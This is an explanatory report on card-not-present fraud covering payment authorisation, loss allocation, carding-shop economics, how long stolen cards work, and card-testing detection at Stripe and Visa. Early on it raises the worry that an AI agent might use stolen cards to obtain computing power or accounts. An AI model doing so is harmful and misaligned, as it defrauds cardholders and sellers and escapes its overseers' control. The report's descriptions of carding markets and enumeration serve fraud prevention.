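# Card-not-present fraud: how stolen-card purchases are detected and reversed, and how long the purchased services last

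## How an online card payment works and who pays when it is fraudulent

Card-not-present (CNP) fraud is the use of stolen card details to buy something online, by phone or by post. The thief usually needs only the card number, the expiry date and a few other details, and the cardholder may not learn of the purchase until it appears on a statement. CNP fraud made up 85 per cent of card fraud cases in Britain in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body.

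A thief who buys goods with a stolen card can resell them. A service, such as a subscription or rented computing power, keeps working until the seller cuts it off, so its value to the thief depends on how quickly the cardholder, the banks or the seller spot the fraud. This delay also matters for a newer worry, that an AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on its own) might use stolen cards to obtain computing power or accounts.

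### One 100-dollar purchase

Suppose a new customer buys 100 dollars of credit from an online software company with a debit card from a large American bank. The customer enters the card details at checkout, and a payment processor, the company that connects the seller to the card system, uses them to create a payment request. The processor sends the request to the acquirer, the bank that takes card payments on the seller's behalf. The acquirer forwards it through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave the cardholder the card. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns by the same route. This exchange is called authorisation and takes seconds.

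According to *How payment processing works*, a guide from the large processor Worldpay, the issuer confirms that the account is in good standing and holds enough money. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that the issuer also checks the card's status and applies its own risk rules. If the issuer approves the payment, it commonly places a hold on the funds. A 100-dollar hold lowers the cardholder's available balance by 100 dollars, but no money has moved yet.

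The seller then confirms that it wants to collect the money, a step called capture. A shop that posts goods may wait until it ships them, but a software company has little reason to wait. After capture, the banks exchange final amounts (clearing) and pay one another (settlement). Increase's *Visa*, a guide from a payments company, describes authorisation as the immediate approval and clearing as a later confirmation. Sasmal's *Card Network Processing* gives a typical timetable in which clearing happens at the end of the business day, settlement follows one or two days later, and the money reaches the seller's account within one to three days. The Philadelphia Fed (2013) considers the sequence complete only when the seller's bank account receives the money and the buyer's account shows the debit.

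The seller receives less than 100 dollars, partly because the acquirer pays the issuer a fee called interchange. For debit cards from banks with at least 10 billion dollars in assets, the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* caps this fee at 21 cents plus 0.05 per cent of the purchase, and allows one more cent for issuers that meet fraud-prevention standards. Such an issuer can therefore earn at most 27 cents on this purchase. The network and the acquirer also charge fees.

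The software company probably adds the credit to the customer's account as soon as the approval arrives. The customer can then spend all of it before the company is paid, and well before the cardholder reads a statement.

Each party decides on partial information. The seller knows what the customer ordered, the email address, the device, and how the customer behaved on the site, but it cannot see the cardholder's balance or spending elsewhere. The issuer has years of the cardholder's spending records, but it normally learns little about this purchase beyond the amount, the time, and the seller's name, line of business and country. A processor may have handled payments from the same card or device at other sellers it serves, and a network handles payments between thousands of banks. Only the issuer can approve the payment, but the seller or its processor can refuse the order before asking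 the issuer, and the seller can still cancel after an approval.

### Why approval does not prove who is paying

An online checkout usually asks for the card number, the expiry date and the three- or four-digit security code. Many sellers also ask for the billing address, which some issuers compare with their records. These details stay the same from one purchase to the next, so anyone who has copied them can enter them just as the cardholder would. In a shop terminal, by contrast, the card's chip produces a new code for each payment, which someone with only the copied details cannot reproduce.

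An approval therefore means that the account exists, the money is available, and the request broke none of the issuer's rules. It gives very little information about who is making the purchase.

"Authorised" has two meanings in card payments. In the card business, a payment is authorised when the issuer approves it. In payment law and fraud statistics, it is authorised when the account holder consents to it. So when a stolen-card purchase succeeds, the issuer has authorised it, but it still counts as an unauthorised payment because the account holder did not consent. Identity checks do not always prevent this. UK Finance reports that criminals trick cardholders into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks send them, then use the codes to complete purchases or load the card into a digital wallet. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European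 Central Bank (ECB) acknowledges that, legally, passing an identity check does not automatically mean the payer agreed to the payment.

### Who bears the loss

When a cardholder reports a CNP payment as fraud, the issuer normally refunds the cardholder and recovers the money from the seller through a chargeback, the forced return of a disputed payment. The software company in the example loses the 100 dollars after it has already supplied the service, and often also pays a fee. If it has gone out of business, its acquirer has to cover the sum. The main exception is when the seller has used 3-D Secure, a protocol by which the issuer checks the cardholder's identity during the payment. The issuer then generally bears the loss.

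The law protects cardholders from most fraud losses. *Flow of information* (Johansson, 2016) reports that in the United States, Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability to 50 dollars for credit cards, and Regulation E gives similar protection for debit cards. UK Finance reports that British banks refund customers in almost all cases.

Sellers absorbed 65.1 per cent of card-not-present fraud losses in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's survey of large debit card issuers. Based on the underlying loss rates, issuers bore about 22 per cent and cardholders about 13 per cent. Cardholders are therefore not fully protected, even though the system is designed to protect them. In *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, Hayashi (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that cardholders' loss rate was still rising but did not determine why.

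Customers bear a larger share of losses in the European figures. Payment users bore 38 per cent of losses from card payment fraud in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB, with national shares ranging from about 12 per cent to more than 87 per cent. These figures include fraud in shops with lost or stolen physical cards, so they overlap only partly with CNP fraud. The two authorities suspect that some countries interpret the legal terms "authorisation" and "gross negligence" in ways that make customers bear the losses, though they say inconsistent reporting may also be a factor.

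Sellers think the American split is unfair. Their lobby group, the Merchants Payments Coalition, points out in *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* that sellers' share of all debit fraud losses rose from 46.9 to 49.9 per cent between 2021 and 2023, while the banks' share fell from 33.4 to 28.3 per cent. The Federal Reserve attributes the longer trend to shopping moving online, where sellers have borne most of the loss throughout. Within CNP fraud, sellers' share fell slightly between 2011 and 2023.

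The coalition's other complaint, that sellers also prepay for fraud through card fees, is better supported. The Federal Register's *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing* (2023), a proposal to revise the fee cap, confirms that the Federal Reserve based the percentage part of the cap on issuers' fraud losses. That part is 5 basis points, or 5 cents per 100 dollars. Issuers' fraud losses in 2023 averaged 4.96 basis points across all debit and prepaid cards, though prepaid cards raise that average. Sellers as a group therefore pay issuers roughly what issuers lose to fraud, in addition to bearing their own fraud losses.

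This division of losses affects how hard each party works to detect fraud. An issuer that had to absorb a fraudulent 100-dollar payment would lose as much as it earns in interchange on about 370 genuine payments of that size. If the seller absorbs the loss, the issuer mainly has to spend staff time, replace the card and deal with an unhappy customer. So the issuer, which knows the cardholder best, often has less at stake in a CNP payment than the seller, which may be dealing with the customer for the first time. Sellers therefore screen orders themselves or pay processors to do it.

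Issuers still spent 2.8 cents per transaction on fraud prevention in 2023, compared with 2.4 cents lost to fraud, according to the Federal Reserve's survey, which covers purchases in shops as well as online. No one aims for zero fraud, because a wrongly refused payment costs the seller a sale and the issuer its fee, and the cardholder may use another bank's card next time.

### Stolen cards, hijacked accounts and disputed purchases

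Three kinds of problem can look the same to a seller because each ends with a customer's payment being reversed. One is stolen-card fraud, in which an outsider uses someone's card details without their knowledge. The person who receives the goods may also be innocent. UK Finance describes criminals who advertise discounted items on social media, keep the shopper's money, and order the item from a genuine shop with somebody else's card.

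UK Finance uses "account takeover" to mean a criminal taking over another person's genuine card account. It counts this separately from CNP fraud, and recorded about 82,000 cases totalling 37.8 million pounds in 2025. Online sellers use the term more broadly, to include an intruder logging in as an existing customer and spending with the saved card. The intruder benefits from the customer's good payment history, which a new account lacks.

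The last kind, which the industry calls friendly fraud, involves no thief. A cardholder disputes a purchase that they or a relative made, perhaps because they don't recognize the name on the statement or want to avoid paying. According to Adams (2026), in *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found*, the Dutch processor Adyen regards friendly fraud as a growing threat obscured by the fall in overall payment crime. Because the seller receives a claim of fraud whether or not a card was stolen, a count of chargebacks overstates the number of stolen cards, and the date of a chargeback helps establish when a thief was active only if there was a thief.

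Card-not-present (CNP) fraud is separate from scams in which a criminal persuades the victim to send a bank transfer. Those scams cost British victims 576.4 million pounds in 2025, more than CNP fraud did, but they involve no stolen card, and the account holder knows about the payment.

### How much CNP fraud there is

The most useful measure is the CNP fraud rate, which is the value of CNP fraud divided by the value of all CNP payments. Hayashi calculated this rate for American non-prepaid debit cards from the Federal Reserve's survey and found that it rose between 2021 and 2023 on both types of US card network. Dual-message networks, which include Visa and Mastercard, typically send one message to authorise a payment and another to clear it. The rise on these networks nearly cancelled a small decline over the previous two years. Single-message networks, such as Star and Pulse, use one message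 for both steps and were developed around PIN payments in shops. Their CNP fraud rate rose by more than 10 basis points, and sellers' losses on them rose from 5.4 to 12.8 basis points.

Sellers' loss rate on single-message networks had more than doubled but was still slightly below the rate on dual-message networks. Single-message networks carried only 5 per cent of the value of CNP debit payments in 2023, so a modest amount of fraud can change their rate considerably. Dividing the Federal Reserve's loss figures by the CNP share of each network type's payments gives 12.8 basis points for sellers on single-message networks, which matches Hayashi's figure, and about 14 for sellers on dual-message networks. The total rates in the first two rows below come from the same calculation.

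| Cards | Year | CNP fraud (basis points of CNP value) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit, single-message networks | 2023 | about 23 | calculated from Federal Reserve |
| US debit, dual-message networks | 2023 | about 20 | calculated from Federal Reserve |
| Australia, credit and debit | 2023 | 19.2 | Hayashi |
| European Economic Area, credit and debit | 2023 | 10.3 | Hayashi |
| European Economic Area, remote card payments | 2024 | 9.1 | EBA and ECB |

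The American rows leave out credit cards, so small differences between countries, such as that between Australia and the United States, mean little. Europe's level is about half theirs, plausibly because it requires identity checks on many online payments. The EBA and ECB found that card fraud rates were about seventeen times higher when the other party to the payment was outside the European Economic Area, where such checks may not apply, than for domestic payments. Payments abroad differ in other ways too, so the checks cannot account for all of that difference. The apparent fall from 10.3 to 9.1 is weak evidence of improvement, because the figures come from different editions of the European report and the authorities warn against comparing editions.

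By value, remote payments made up about 28 per cent of European card payments in 2024 and 83 per cent of card fraud, which totalled 1.3 billion euros. Theft of card details accounted for more than 56 per cent of the remote fraud by value.

In Britain, UK Finance put CNP losses for 2025 at 423.5 million pounds, up 3 per cent on the year, across 3.2 million cases, up 13 per cent. Each case is one defrauded card on which money was lost, and the losses are counted before any recovery by the bank. Total losses are slightly lower than in 2016, but the number of cases has more than doubled, so the average loss per case has fallen from 300 pounds to 132. UK Finance says passcodes and similar checks have helped push the average down.

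Sums elsewhere are small too. The average fraudulent CNP debit payment in the United States was 73 dollars in 2023, and the average fraudulent card payment of any kind in Europe was 76 euros in 2024. These averages are per payment, whereas the British figure is per card and may cover several purchases. The averages could be low because banks and sellers stop most stolen cards early, or because thieves choose amounts unlikely to trigger a check, a possibility the EBA and ECB raise.

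## How stolen card data is sold and how quickly it loses value

Thieves who copy card numbers often sell them instead of using them. They usually sell them through a carding shop, a criminal website that looks much like an ordinary online shop, with a search page, a basket and a help desk. Outsiders normally see only what such a shop advertises, but in 2019 someone hacked one of the largest and leaked its database to KrebsOnSecurity (2020), a security news site, which gave a copy to researchers at New York University. Their study, *Swiped* (Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues, 2021), covers January 2015 to January 2019. It does not name the shop because it was still trading.

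### Thieves, shops and buyers

Carding shops sell two kinds of data. Magnetic-stripe data is copied from a card's stripe and includes a verification code that is not printed on the card. Criminals write this data onto a blank card and use it in physical stores. Card-not-present (CNP) data consists of the details needed to pay online, including the security code printed on the card. The two codes differ so that data stolen in one setting should not work in the other.

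Thieves collect stripe data from infected shop terminals and from skimmers, which are card readers hidden in cash machines and fuel pumps. They collect CNP data from hacked online shops and payment processors, malicious software on shoppers' computers, and phishing pages. Buying an online service with a stolen card requires CNP data.

Bulakh and Gupta, in *Characterizing Credit Card Black Markets on the Web*, divide card fraud into four steps. Someone steals the data, a shop acquires it, the shop offers it for sale, and a buyer tries to turn it into money or goods. According to the security company Group-IB, some shops steal the data themselves or buy it outright, but the most popular arrangement is a marketplace, where independent sellers upload data and the shop keeps a percentage of each sale.

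The shop in *Swiped* was a marketplace of this sort, with 121 sellers and about 68,000 buyers. Its two administrators vetted the sellers, set the prices, advertised on criminal forums and took payment in bitcoin. Sellers negotiated their commission for each batch and received between 45 and 90 per cent of the sale price. The average was 81 per cent for CNP data and 55 per cent for stripe data. Aliapoulios and colleagues suggest that CNP sellers could demand more because there were so few of them. Only 11 sellers supplied CNP data, and the largest brought in almost 60 per cent of CNP revenue.

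The thief may also have to share the proceeds. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* describes a service, discovered in 2025, that installs and runs card-stealing code on hacked shopping sites. Thieves can pay for it with half the proceeds from selling the stolen data.

It is less clear how far individual sellers specialise by product. In *All Your Cards Are Belong To Us*, Haslebacher, Onaolapo and Stringhini (2016) followed five carding forums for three months. They expected most sellers to deal in a single product but did not find this. In the leaked shop records, however, only eight sellers supplied both stripe and CNP data. Some of the difference could arise because forum sellers can advertise anything, whereas the shop's records cover completed sales.

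Most buyers spent little. The median buyer who bought only CNP data made three purchases that were not refunded and spent $34.25 after refunds. About 9 per cent of buyers accounted for 81 per cent of all spending. The administrators did not vet buyers, and they answered beginners' questions through the help desk, so inexperienced people could take part.

### Validity checks and refunds

A buyer cannot tell from a card number whether the issuer has already blocked the card. The shop therefore offered to check cards for 50 cents each. The researchers presume it did this by trying to authorise a small purchase, a form of card testing. If the issuer declined, the shop automatically refunded the price of the card. It limited the time buyers had to claim a refund and the number of refunds each could receive. It also sold each card only once, to reassure buyers that no other customer had used it.

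Before listing a batch, the administrators also ran 20 randomly chosen cards from it through a checker and advertised the proportion that worked. A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate. If 70 per cent of the cards in a batch worked, the sample could easily show anything from 50 to 90 per cent.

Refunds took 34.1 million of the shop's 103.9 million dollars in gross revenue, and commissions took another 46 million, leaving 23.8 million before wages, advertising and computers. Over time the administrators allowed refunds on far fewer CNP cards, from 96 per cent of those added in 2015 to 17 per cent of those added in 2018 and none in January 2019. They told customers this was because they could not check CNP cards accurately.

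### What the leaked records contain

The leaked shop records might have been fake, so the researchers tested them. Security companies confirmed that the entries matched listings they had copied from the live site. Test purchases made on behalf of banks appeared in the database. Of about 260,000 bitcoin addresses in the records, 96.2 per cent also appeared on the public blockchain. When the researchers recalculated the sellers' commissions, their results differed from the shop's in 0.2 per cent of cases. The data is very probably genuine, though it describes only one shop.

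Sellers listed more than 19 million card numbers from 7,092 banks. CNP cards made up less than 3 per cent of the stock.

| | Magnetic-stripe data | CNP data |
|---|---|---|
| Cards listed | about 19 million | 448,000 |
| Share of listed cards sold | 40% | about 83% |
| Gross revenue | $99.1 million | $4.8 million |
| Median price paid in 2015 | $15.66 | $5.46 |
| Median price paid in 2018 | $12.75 | $14.55 |
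| Sales within four weeks of listing | about 47% | 76% |

The shop sold most of its card-not-present (CNP) data but only a minority of its magnetic stripe data, even though the cheapest stripe data cost 21 cents. The CNP price more than doubled while the stripe price fell. Aliapoulios and colleagues conclude that the shop could have sold more CNP data if it had been able to get more.

The size of the price rise is less certain than its direction, because the shop listed its first CNP cards in October 2015 and the 2015 median covers only about three months. Other evidence also suggests a rise. At one of the shops that Bulakh and Gupta monitored in 2014 and 2015, CNP data cost $8.47 on average and stripe data $16.25. By 2020, KrebsOnSecurity reported that the two kinds cost roughly the same across several shops, after a period when CNP data had cost less than half as much. Older prices are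 too inconsistent to extend the trend backwards. For 2008, one study recorded prices of $2 to $8 a card, while Haslebacher and colleagues cite a source that found cards for six cents.

The shortage of CNP data was surprising because earlier research in Britain had found that criminals moved to online fraud when banks put chips in cards, which made stripe data harder to use. From October 2015, new liability rules encouraged American merchants to read the chip, yet the shop's supply of stripe data kept growing. Damon McCoy, who co-wrote the study, told KrebsOnSecurity that fraud could shift online only as far as the supply of CNP data allowed. The study doesn't show whether other shops had the same shortage, which may have arisen because this one attracted sellers of stripe data.

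### Can sales records reveal how long a card keeps working?

Three in four CNP sales took place within four weeks of listing. This does not show that CNP cards go stale in about a month, because a small batch of scarce cards would sell quickly even if every card in it worked for years. CNP data was scarce, the typical batch held only 564 cards, and the shop gave its best customers exclusive access for the first hours. Stripe data sold more slowly, even though the shop's operators told customers that it was the kind that spoiled.

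When several cardholders report fraud, issuers compare their past purchases to find a seller that all of them used. This seller, called the common point of purchase, is probably where the thieves got the data, so issuers can flag other cards used there before anyone misuses them. According to the operators, this steadily made batches of stripe data unusable, whereas stolen CNP cards often had no common point of purchase, so the share that remained valid was steadier. The researchers could not verify this explanation. It also cannot hold for all CNP data, because card-stealing code on a single online shop creates a common point of purchase.

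Prices appear to fit the operators' account, but the stable price of CNP data is weak evidence that the cards themselves lasted. The median price of stripe data fell from 18.48 dollars for new stock to 2.91 dollars after 20 weeks or more, while the price of CNP data hardly changed with age. The shop set these prices itself, and for CNP data they varied little with quality. CNP batches advertised as more than 95 per cent valid cost on average less than a dollar more than batches advertised as under 40 per cent valid, compared with a gap of over 30 dollars for stripe data. A gradual loss of validity would therefore barely affect the price of CNP data.

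Refunds come closer to a direct measurement of how many cards had failed. Buyers checked every refundable CNP card they bought. About 45 per cent of the 374,000 CNP cards sold, or roughly 168,000, were refundable, and the shop refunded 49,500. Around 29 per cent of the refundable cards had therefore failed by the time buyers checked them. If non-refundable cards failed at the same rate, a buyer paying the overall median price of 12.61 dollars spent about 18 dollars for each card that worked.

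Even this measure captures only one moment. A card may fail because its issuer has blocked it, because the account is empty, or because the checker is faulty, and the operators distrusted their own card-not-present checks. Buyers who claimed refunds on more than 40 per cent of their purchases lost the right to refunds, which would have kept the refund rate down. The mix of refundable cards also changed every year. Aliapoulios and colleagues warn that, because the rules changed so often, refund trends cannot directly show how well issuers detect fraud.

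The records also can't be used to measure how long a stolen card keeps working, because they give the date of listing but not the date of theft, and they contain nothing about what buyers did with the cards. A card that passed its check might have failed an hour later or worked until it expired. The study did find that a substantial minority of CNP cards no longer passed a check when they sold, and that people still bought some that had been on sale for months. To find out how long a typical card lasts, researchers would need issuers' records of when they blocked each stolen card, matched to the date of the theft.

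In *SoK*, a 2025 review of 15 years of research on stolen-data markets, the Cambridge researchers Marjanov and Hutchings conclude that criminals make most of their use of stolen data within a month of its appearing on a market. The experiments behind that conclusion used email accounts, social media accounts and online documents, which researchers leaked on purpose to watch who opened them. In a separate study of hijacked Google accounts, half of the access attempts came within seven hours. Thieves evidently hurry to use stolen passwords, but the one-month figure can also mislead here because none of these experiments involved payment cards.

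### Shop closures and police action

Several of the largest shops have closed since the period covered by the leaked records. The operator of Joker's Stash, once the biggest, shut it in January 2021. Police closed Ferum Shop and Trump's Dumps in early 2022. UniCC, which took an estimated 358 million dollars in cryptocurrency over its lifetime, shut down at about the same time. Group-IB attributes UniCC's closure to the operators' "age and fatigue" in one passage and to the police in another. It thinks criminals also moved away from card shops because ransomware pays better and checks on online payments have become stronger. Gemini Advisory, another company that tracks stolen cards, says Russia's action against cybercrime in 2022 and its invasion of Ukraine also disrupted the trade.

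BidenCash opened in March 2022 and charged a fee on every transaction. American and Dutch authorities seized about 145 of its web domains in June 2025 (Paganini, 2025, *Law enforcement seized the carding marketplace BidenCash*). By then it had more than 117,000 users and had handled over 15 million card records (Roy, 2025, *Illicit domains and crypto seized in US takedown of BidenCash darknet marketplace*). BidenCash did not reopen, but its market share had already been falling. Police also disrupted at least five other card markets in 2025, and Recorded Future found that most of them kept posting cards at related addresses.

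Bulakh and Gupta saw the same mixture a decade earlier. One shop they followed changed its address twice within months. Another went offline when police arrested its owner and was still offline when Bulakh and Gupta finished their paper. The shop in *Swiped* survived the theft of its whole database, and Group-IB lists it as still active.

American prosecutors have since charged people behind the markets. One of the men behind Rydox, which sold stolen personal information and fraud tools, pleaded guilty in September 2026 and faces at least two years in prison (Greig, *Rydox cybercriminal marketplace operator pleads guilty following co-conspirator brothers's deportation*). In November 2026 a 21-year-old man extradited from Kosovo appeared in court in Milwaukee, accused of selling stolen cards on a large scale, and he is in custody awaiting trial. Investigators found 2.7 million card numbers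 in his possession, and the FBI had secretly bought more than 27,000 before it could identify him (Colliander, 2026, *FBI hittade 2,7 miljoner betalkortsnummer hos 21-åring*). If the allegation is true, he held about six times as many card numbers as the *Swiped* shop listed for CNP use in four years, though some of his may be stripe data.

Marjanov and Hutchings tried to find out whether markets are becoming shorter-lived. They found opening and closing dates for 46 markets named in earlier research, 29 of which had closed. The closed markets had lasted four years on average, and those that opened later had shorter lives (a correlation of −0.38). Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a market that opened in 2020 and had closed by the mid-2024 count could have lasted at most about four years, while one that opened in 2008 could have lasted sixteen. Markets may well be closing sooner,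 as frequent police action would suggest, but the correlation overstates the evidence for this.

Their finding about research coverage is firmer. Researchers watched markets for a median of just over six months, and the average study covered about 17 per cent of a market's life. Few studies followed a market to its end, when operators may have less reason to protect their reputation by refunding dead cards. With four years of complete records, *Swiped* has far better coverage than most studies, but it too covers only the early part of a shop's life.

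### How many stolen cards are on sale now

No public authority counts the stolen cards for sale, so the recent figures come from companies that sell fraud intelligence and benefit when the threat looks large. The most detailed count comes from Recorded Future, which Mastercard bought for $2.65 billion, according to the trade publication Payments Dive.

Recorded Future counted 142 million card records posted for sale on criminal markets in 2025, 34 million (19 per cent) fewer than in 2024. The headline figure of 269 million in its report on 2024 (Recorded Future, 2025) is not comparable, because it also includes cards posted on the open web. The company found roughly another 142 million records given away free in 2025, a rise of 26 per cent, but many of these lacked the name and address needed for an online purchase.

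Only 15 per cent of the records for sale in 2025 could be used to make a counterfeit card for in-person purchases. The rest were CNP data, which made up less than 3 per cent of the stock in *Swiped*. *Swiped* covers one shop and the 2025 figure covers a large group of markets, but the gap is so wide that the leaked records are a poor guide to how much of the stock is CNP data today. Thieves now have ready-made tools for stealing card details at online checkouts. Recorded Future estimates that these tools compromised more than 23 million transactions in 2025, though the figure in one of the report's captions is more than 16 million.

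A card record on sale may not work. *Carding ecosystem* (2025), from the security company Outpost24, describes markets full of sellers who pass off invalid or recycled data, or who take the money and vanish. Outpost24's researchers see smaller batches, quieter forums and few skilled newcomers, and they believe the trade is in long-term decline. Recorded Future, another security company, agrees that fewer cards are on sale but describes a supply chain that has become more professional. Both could be right if fewer, more capable criminals now do most of the business.

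The number of cards on sale is also a poor measure of how much fraud takes place. British banks recorded 13 per cent more CNP fraud cases in 2025, while worldwide listings fell by 19 per cent. Listings of European cards rose that year, which may explain some of the difference. Some thieves also use the cards they steal without listing them, and others guess card numbers by repeated attempts.

### A card's life and a service's life

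A stolen card number can be used until the issuer blocks it or it expires. A service bought with it has a separate usable window, which ends when the seller cuts off the service.

In the earlier example of 100 dollars of software credit, the card has to work only for the few seconds of authorisation. If the issuer blocks the card the next morning, no one can charge it again, but the credit stays in the customer's account. The software company does not see the block, so it has to learn of the fraud from a later notice, a chargeback or its own checks. The company may instead find the new customer suspicious and close the account within minutes, while the card keeps working elsewhere for weeks because the cardholder has noticed nothing.

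When a stolen card is blocked, a subscription bought with it may continue until the seller next tries to charge the card. If the card is blocked in the second week of a monthly subscription, for example, the service may end in the fifth, when the renewal payment fails. Prepaid credit has no renewal, so it can remain usable after the card is blocked.

A thief who loses a service can try again with another stolen card, so the price and supply of cards affect how many attempts the thief can afford. How long each successful attempt lasts depends on how quickly the service's seller detects the fraud. A working card cost around $18 between 2015 and 2019, about a quarter of the $73 average for a fraudulent online debit payment in the United States in 2023.

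## Card testing and how it is detected

A thief with a list of stolen card numbers does not know which still work, because some cards have expired or been cancelled. Card testing means making small or failed payments to find out. The shop in *Swiped* sold these checks for 50 cents each. Stripe, a large payment processor, describes testers who run whole lists through a program and sell the working cards to people planning larger purchases.

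The tests usually take place at the checkout of a business that had nothing to do with the theft. The program attempts a tiny payment with each card or tries to save the card to a customer account, which also prompts the issuer to check it. The tester only wants to find out whether the issuer approves the card.

### Known details and guessed details

Some testers have complete card details and want to know whether the issuer will still accept them. Others have only some of the details and guess the rest, which is called enumeration. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) defines enumeration as automated testing through online payments to guess a full card number, a security code or an expiry date.

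The two leave different traces. Someone checking complete details tries many different cards, usually from many banks, and has little reason to try any of them often. The share that issuers decline depends on the quality of the list. They would decline roughly three in ten from a list as good as the refundable CNP cards in *Swiped*, and probably more from an older one.

Nearly all enumeration attempts fail. A three-digit security code has 1,000 possible values, so a person guessing the code for one card should expect about 500 failures before a success. In the payment records, the same card number then appears repeatedly with one detail changing, or a run of similar numbers appears from one bank.

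Both kinds tend to come in bursts. A program sends the payments, so they resemble one another more than real shoppers' payments do. A popular sale also produces a burst, but its customers use different devices, buy different things and mostly have working cards.

Published figures do not cleanly separate enumeration from tests of card details that the thief already had. Visa's report also describes enumeration as a way to validate card details, so its totals probably include some of these tests.

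### What testing costs the seller

Suppose testers find the checkout of the software company that sells 100-dollar credits. The company pays the card networks a small fee on each attempt. If the fee were five cents, a million attempts would cost it 50,000 dollars and bring in almost no sales. Stripe warns that testing can bankrupt a small seller within hours. Stripe sells protection against testing and names no business that failed this way, but the claim is believable given how quickly the fees could add up.

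Successful tests also cost the seller money when cardholders dispute them. For a disputed 50-cent charge, the seller returns the 50 cents, pays a dispute fee that is probably many times larger, and spends staff time on the case. Too many disputes can also put the seller into a card network's monitoring programme, which brings higher fees. Matt Maier, chief executive of the software company AdBlock, recalls in Stripe's account that his firm was "on the cusp of losing the ability to process payments" before it adopted Stripe's fraud tool, Radar.

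That account concerns a surge in card testing between February and August 2022. At its peak, Radar blocked more than 20 million attempts a day, equal to more than a quarter of the payments Stripe handled daily in 2025 (about 50,000 a minute, or 72 million a day). Attempts had already risen more than a hundredfold since 2019, which Stripe links to the number of inexperienced businesses that had moved online.

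### Rate limits, challenges and missing labels

The simplest defence is a rate limit, which caps the number of requests a system processes in a short period. It requires no knowledge of what a fraudulent payment looks like. Stripe added dozens of these limits in 2022 and credits them with blocking nearly 40 million card tests that year, about as many as arrived in two days at the peak.

A rate limit at one seller works badly when the tests are spread over many sellers. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) reports that attackers now distribute their attempts among sellers around the world so that no single seller sees an unusual number. A processor or card network sees payments at many sellers, so it can still detect the pattern.

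Another defence is a challenge, an extra step that is easier for a person than for a program, such as a puzzle on the checkout page or an identity check by the issuer. In *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Stripe's head of data and AI, Emily Sands, explains that real customers, who want the product, generally complete the identity check, whereas fraudsters do not. The check still takes customers' time, so Stripe asks for it selectively.

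Some customers now use AI agents to shop for them, so sellers can no longer treat every automated payment as hostile. *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, a May 2026 product announcement by Bakouch, describes a score that estimates the probability that a malicious bot made a payment. The score has to distinguish malicious bots from legitimate ones, which is harder than distinguishing bots from people.

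Processors also train models to recognise individual test payments, using past payments labelled as tests or as genuine. For ordinary fraud, chargebacks eventually provide many of the labels. They are much less useful for card testing, because a declined payment cannot lead to a chargeback and a cardholder may never notice a charge of 50 cents. The card networks don't label tests either, so Stripe had to develop its own labelling method before it could train a model. It has not explained the method it used in 2022.

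Stripe also cut the time needed to release an improved model from a day or two to under an hour. At 20 million attempts a day, a one-hour delay would expose the old model to about 830,000 tests. Stripe says the changes together halved the number of testing attacks that got past Radar without increasing the rate at which it mistook genuine payments for fraud, though Stripe did not publish that rate.

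Radar has since gained thresholds that change during an attack. Normally it blocks payments whose fraud score exceeds a fixed level. According to Sands, it now also looks for groups of payments whose scores are gradually rising, such as those from one country or one set of banks. If a group appears to come from a few attackers, Radar lowers the blocking threshold for that group only.

### Stripe's Payments Foundation Model

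Card testing is hardest to detect among a large seller's payments. Sands gives the example of a fraudster who scatters a few hundred charges of 30 or 50 cents among a retailer's hundreds of thousands of payments. Each charge looks like an ordinary small purchase, and together they hardly change the retailer's totals.

In May 2025 Stripe announced the Payments Foundation Model, which was trained on tens of billions of payments and meant to help with such cases. The model turns each payment into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar payments have similar numbers. The numbers reflect the card, the seller, the internet address and how the same card or device was used in the preceding minutes.

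Sands says Stripe trained the first version by hiding parts of payment records and having the model fill them in, a method borrowed from language models. Stripe then trained the model further so that similar payments moved closer together and odd ones moved apart. Payments are only partly like language, and The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at Stripe, as saying it was not obvious the approach would work.

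A second, much smaller model takes a sequence of the foundation model's vectors and classifies whether that stretch of traffic contains an attack. A couple of hundred near-identical charges form a tight cluster apart from the retailer's other payments, even though each charge looks ordinary alone. The second model has to be small because it has a few tens of milliseconds at most to run during checkout.

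Stripe first used the foundation model internally to find likely card tests. Human experts checked these cases, and Stripe trained its older model on the ones they confirmed. The older model improved considerably, which suggests that a shortage of good labels had limited its performance.

According to Sands, the share of card testing that Stripe detected at large sellers then rose from 59 to 97 per cent. Stripe advertised the same result in its launch announcement as a 64 per cent increase in detection, because the rise of 38 percentage points is 64 per cent of the original 59. By Stripe's own measure, the share it missed fell from 41 to 3 per cent, a roughly fourteenfold reduction.

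The announcement compares this with an earlier 80 per cent reduction in card testing over two years with the previous models. The 80 per cent is a fall in the amount of testing, while the 64 per cent is a rise in the share detected, so the comparison does not show that the new model is faster, though it gives that impression.

The 97 per cent figure is hard to judge without knowing how Stripe counts an attack. If Stripe counts whole attacks, it might record one as detected even after the tester had already checked a thousand cards. The total also has to include attacks that Stripe missed at the time, but it can include only those that Stripe found later. The foundation model helped to find the labelled examples, so tests that it cannot recognise may be missing from the total, which would make the detection rate look better than it is.

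Stripe has not published a false-positive rate for the new system either, and even a low rate would matter because tests are such a small share of payments. If a retailer had 300,000 payments, of which 200 were tests, a system that caught 97 per cent of the tests would stop 194. If it also blocked one genuine payment in a thousand, it would turn away about 300 real customers.

The Stack called the performance data limited. It interpreted Stripe's more detailed numbers as showing large gains for large users and similar or slightly worse performance elsewhere. It also quoted Paolo Baldriga, an AI adviser at the consultancy Bain & Company, who warned that a model trained on years of old fraud could make both kinds of error as fraud changes. Stripe can retrain its models, so his warning is a reason to measure detection repeatedly. Bakouch's announcement a year later covers several new kinds of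 abuse but gives no new detection rate for card testing, so the 97 per cent figure still rests on the original result.

### How much enumeration there is

Visa runs a system that detects enumeration across its network. The system analyses each attack so that Visa can warn affected acquirers and sellers, and it helps them block the worst attacks. Before blocking anything, Visa reviews how many legitimate payments the block would stop.

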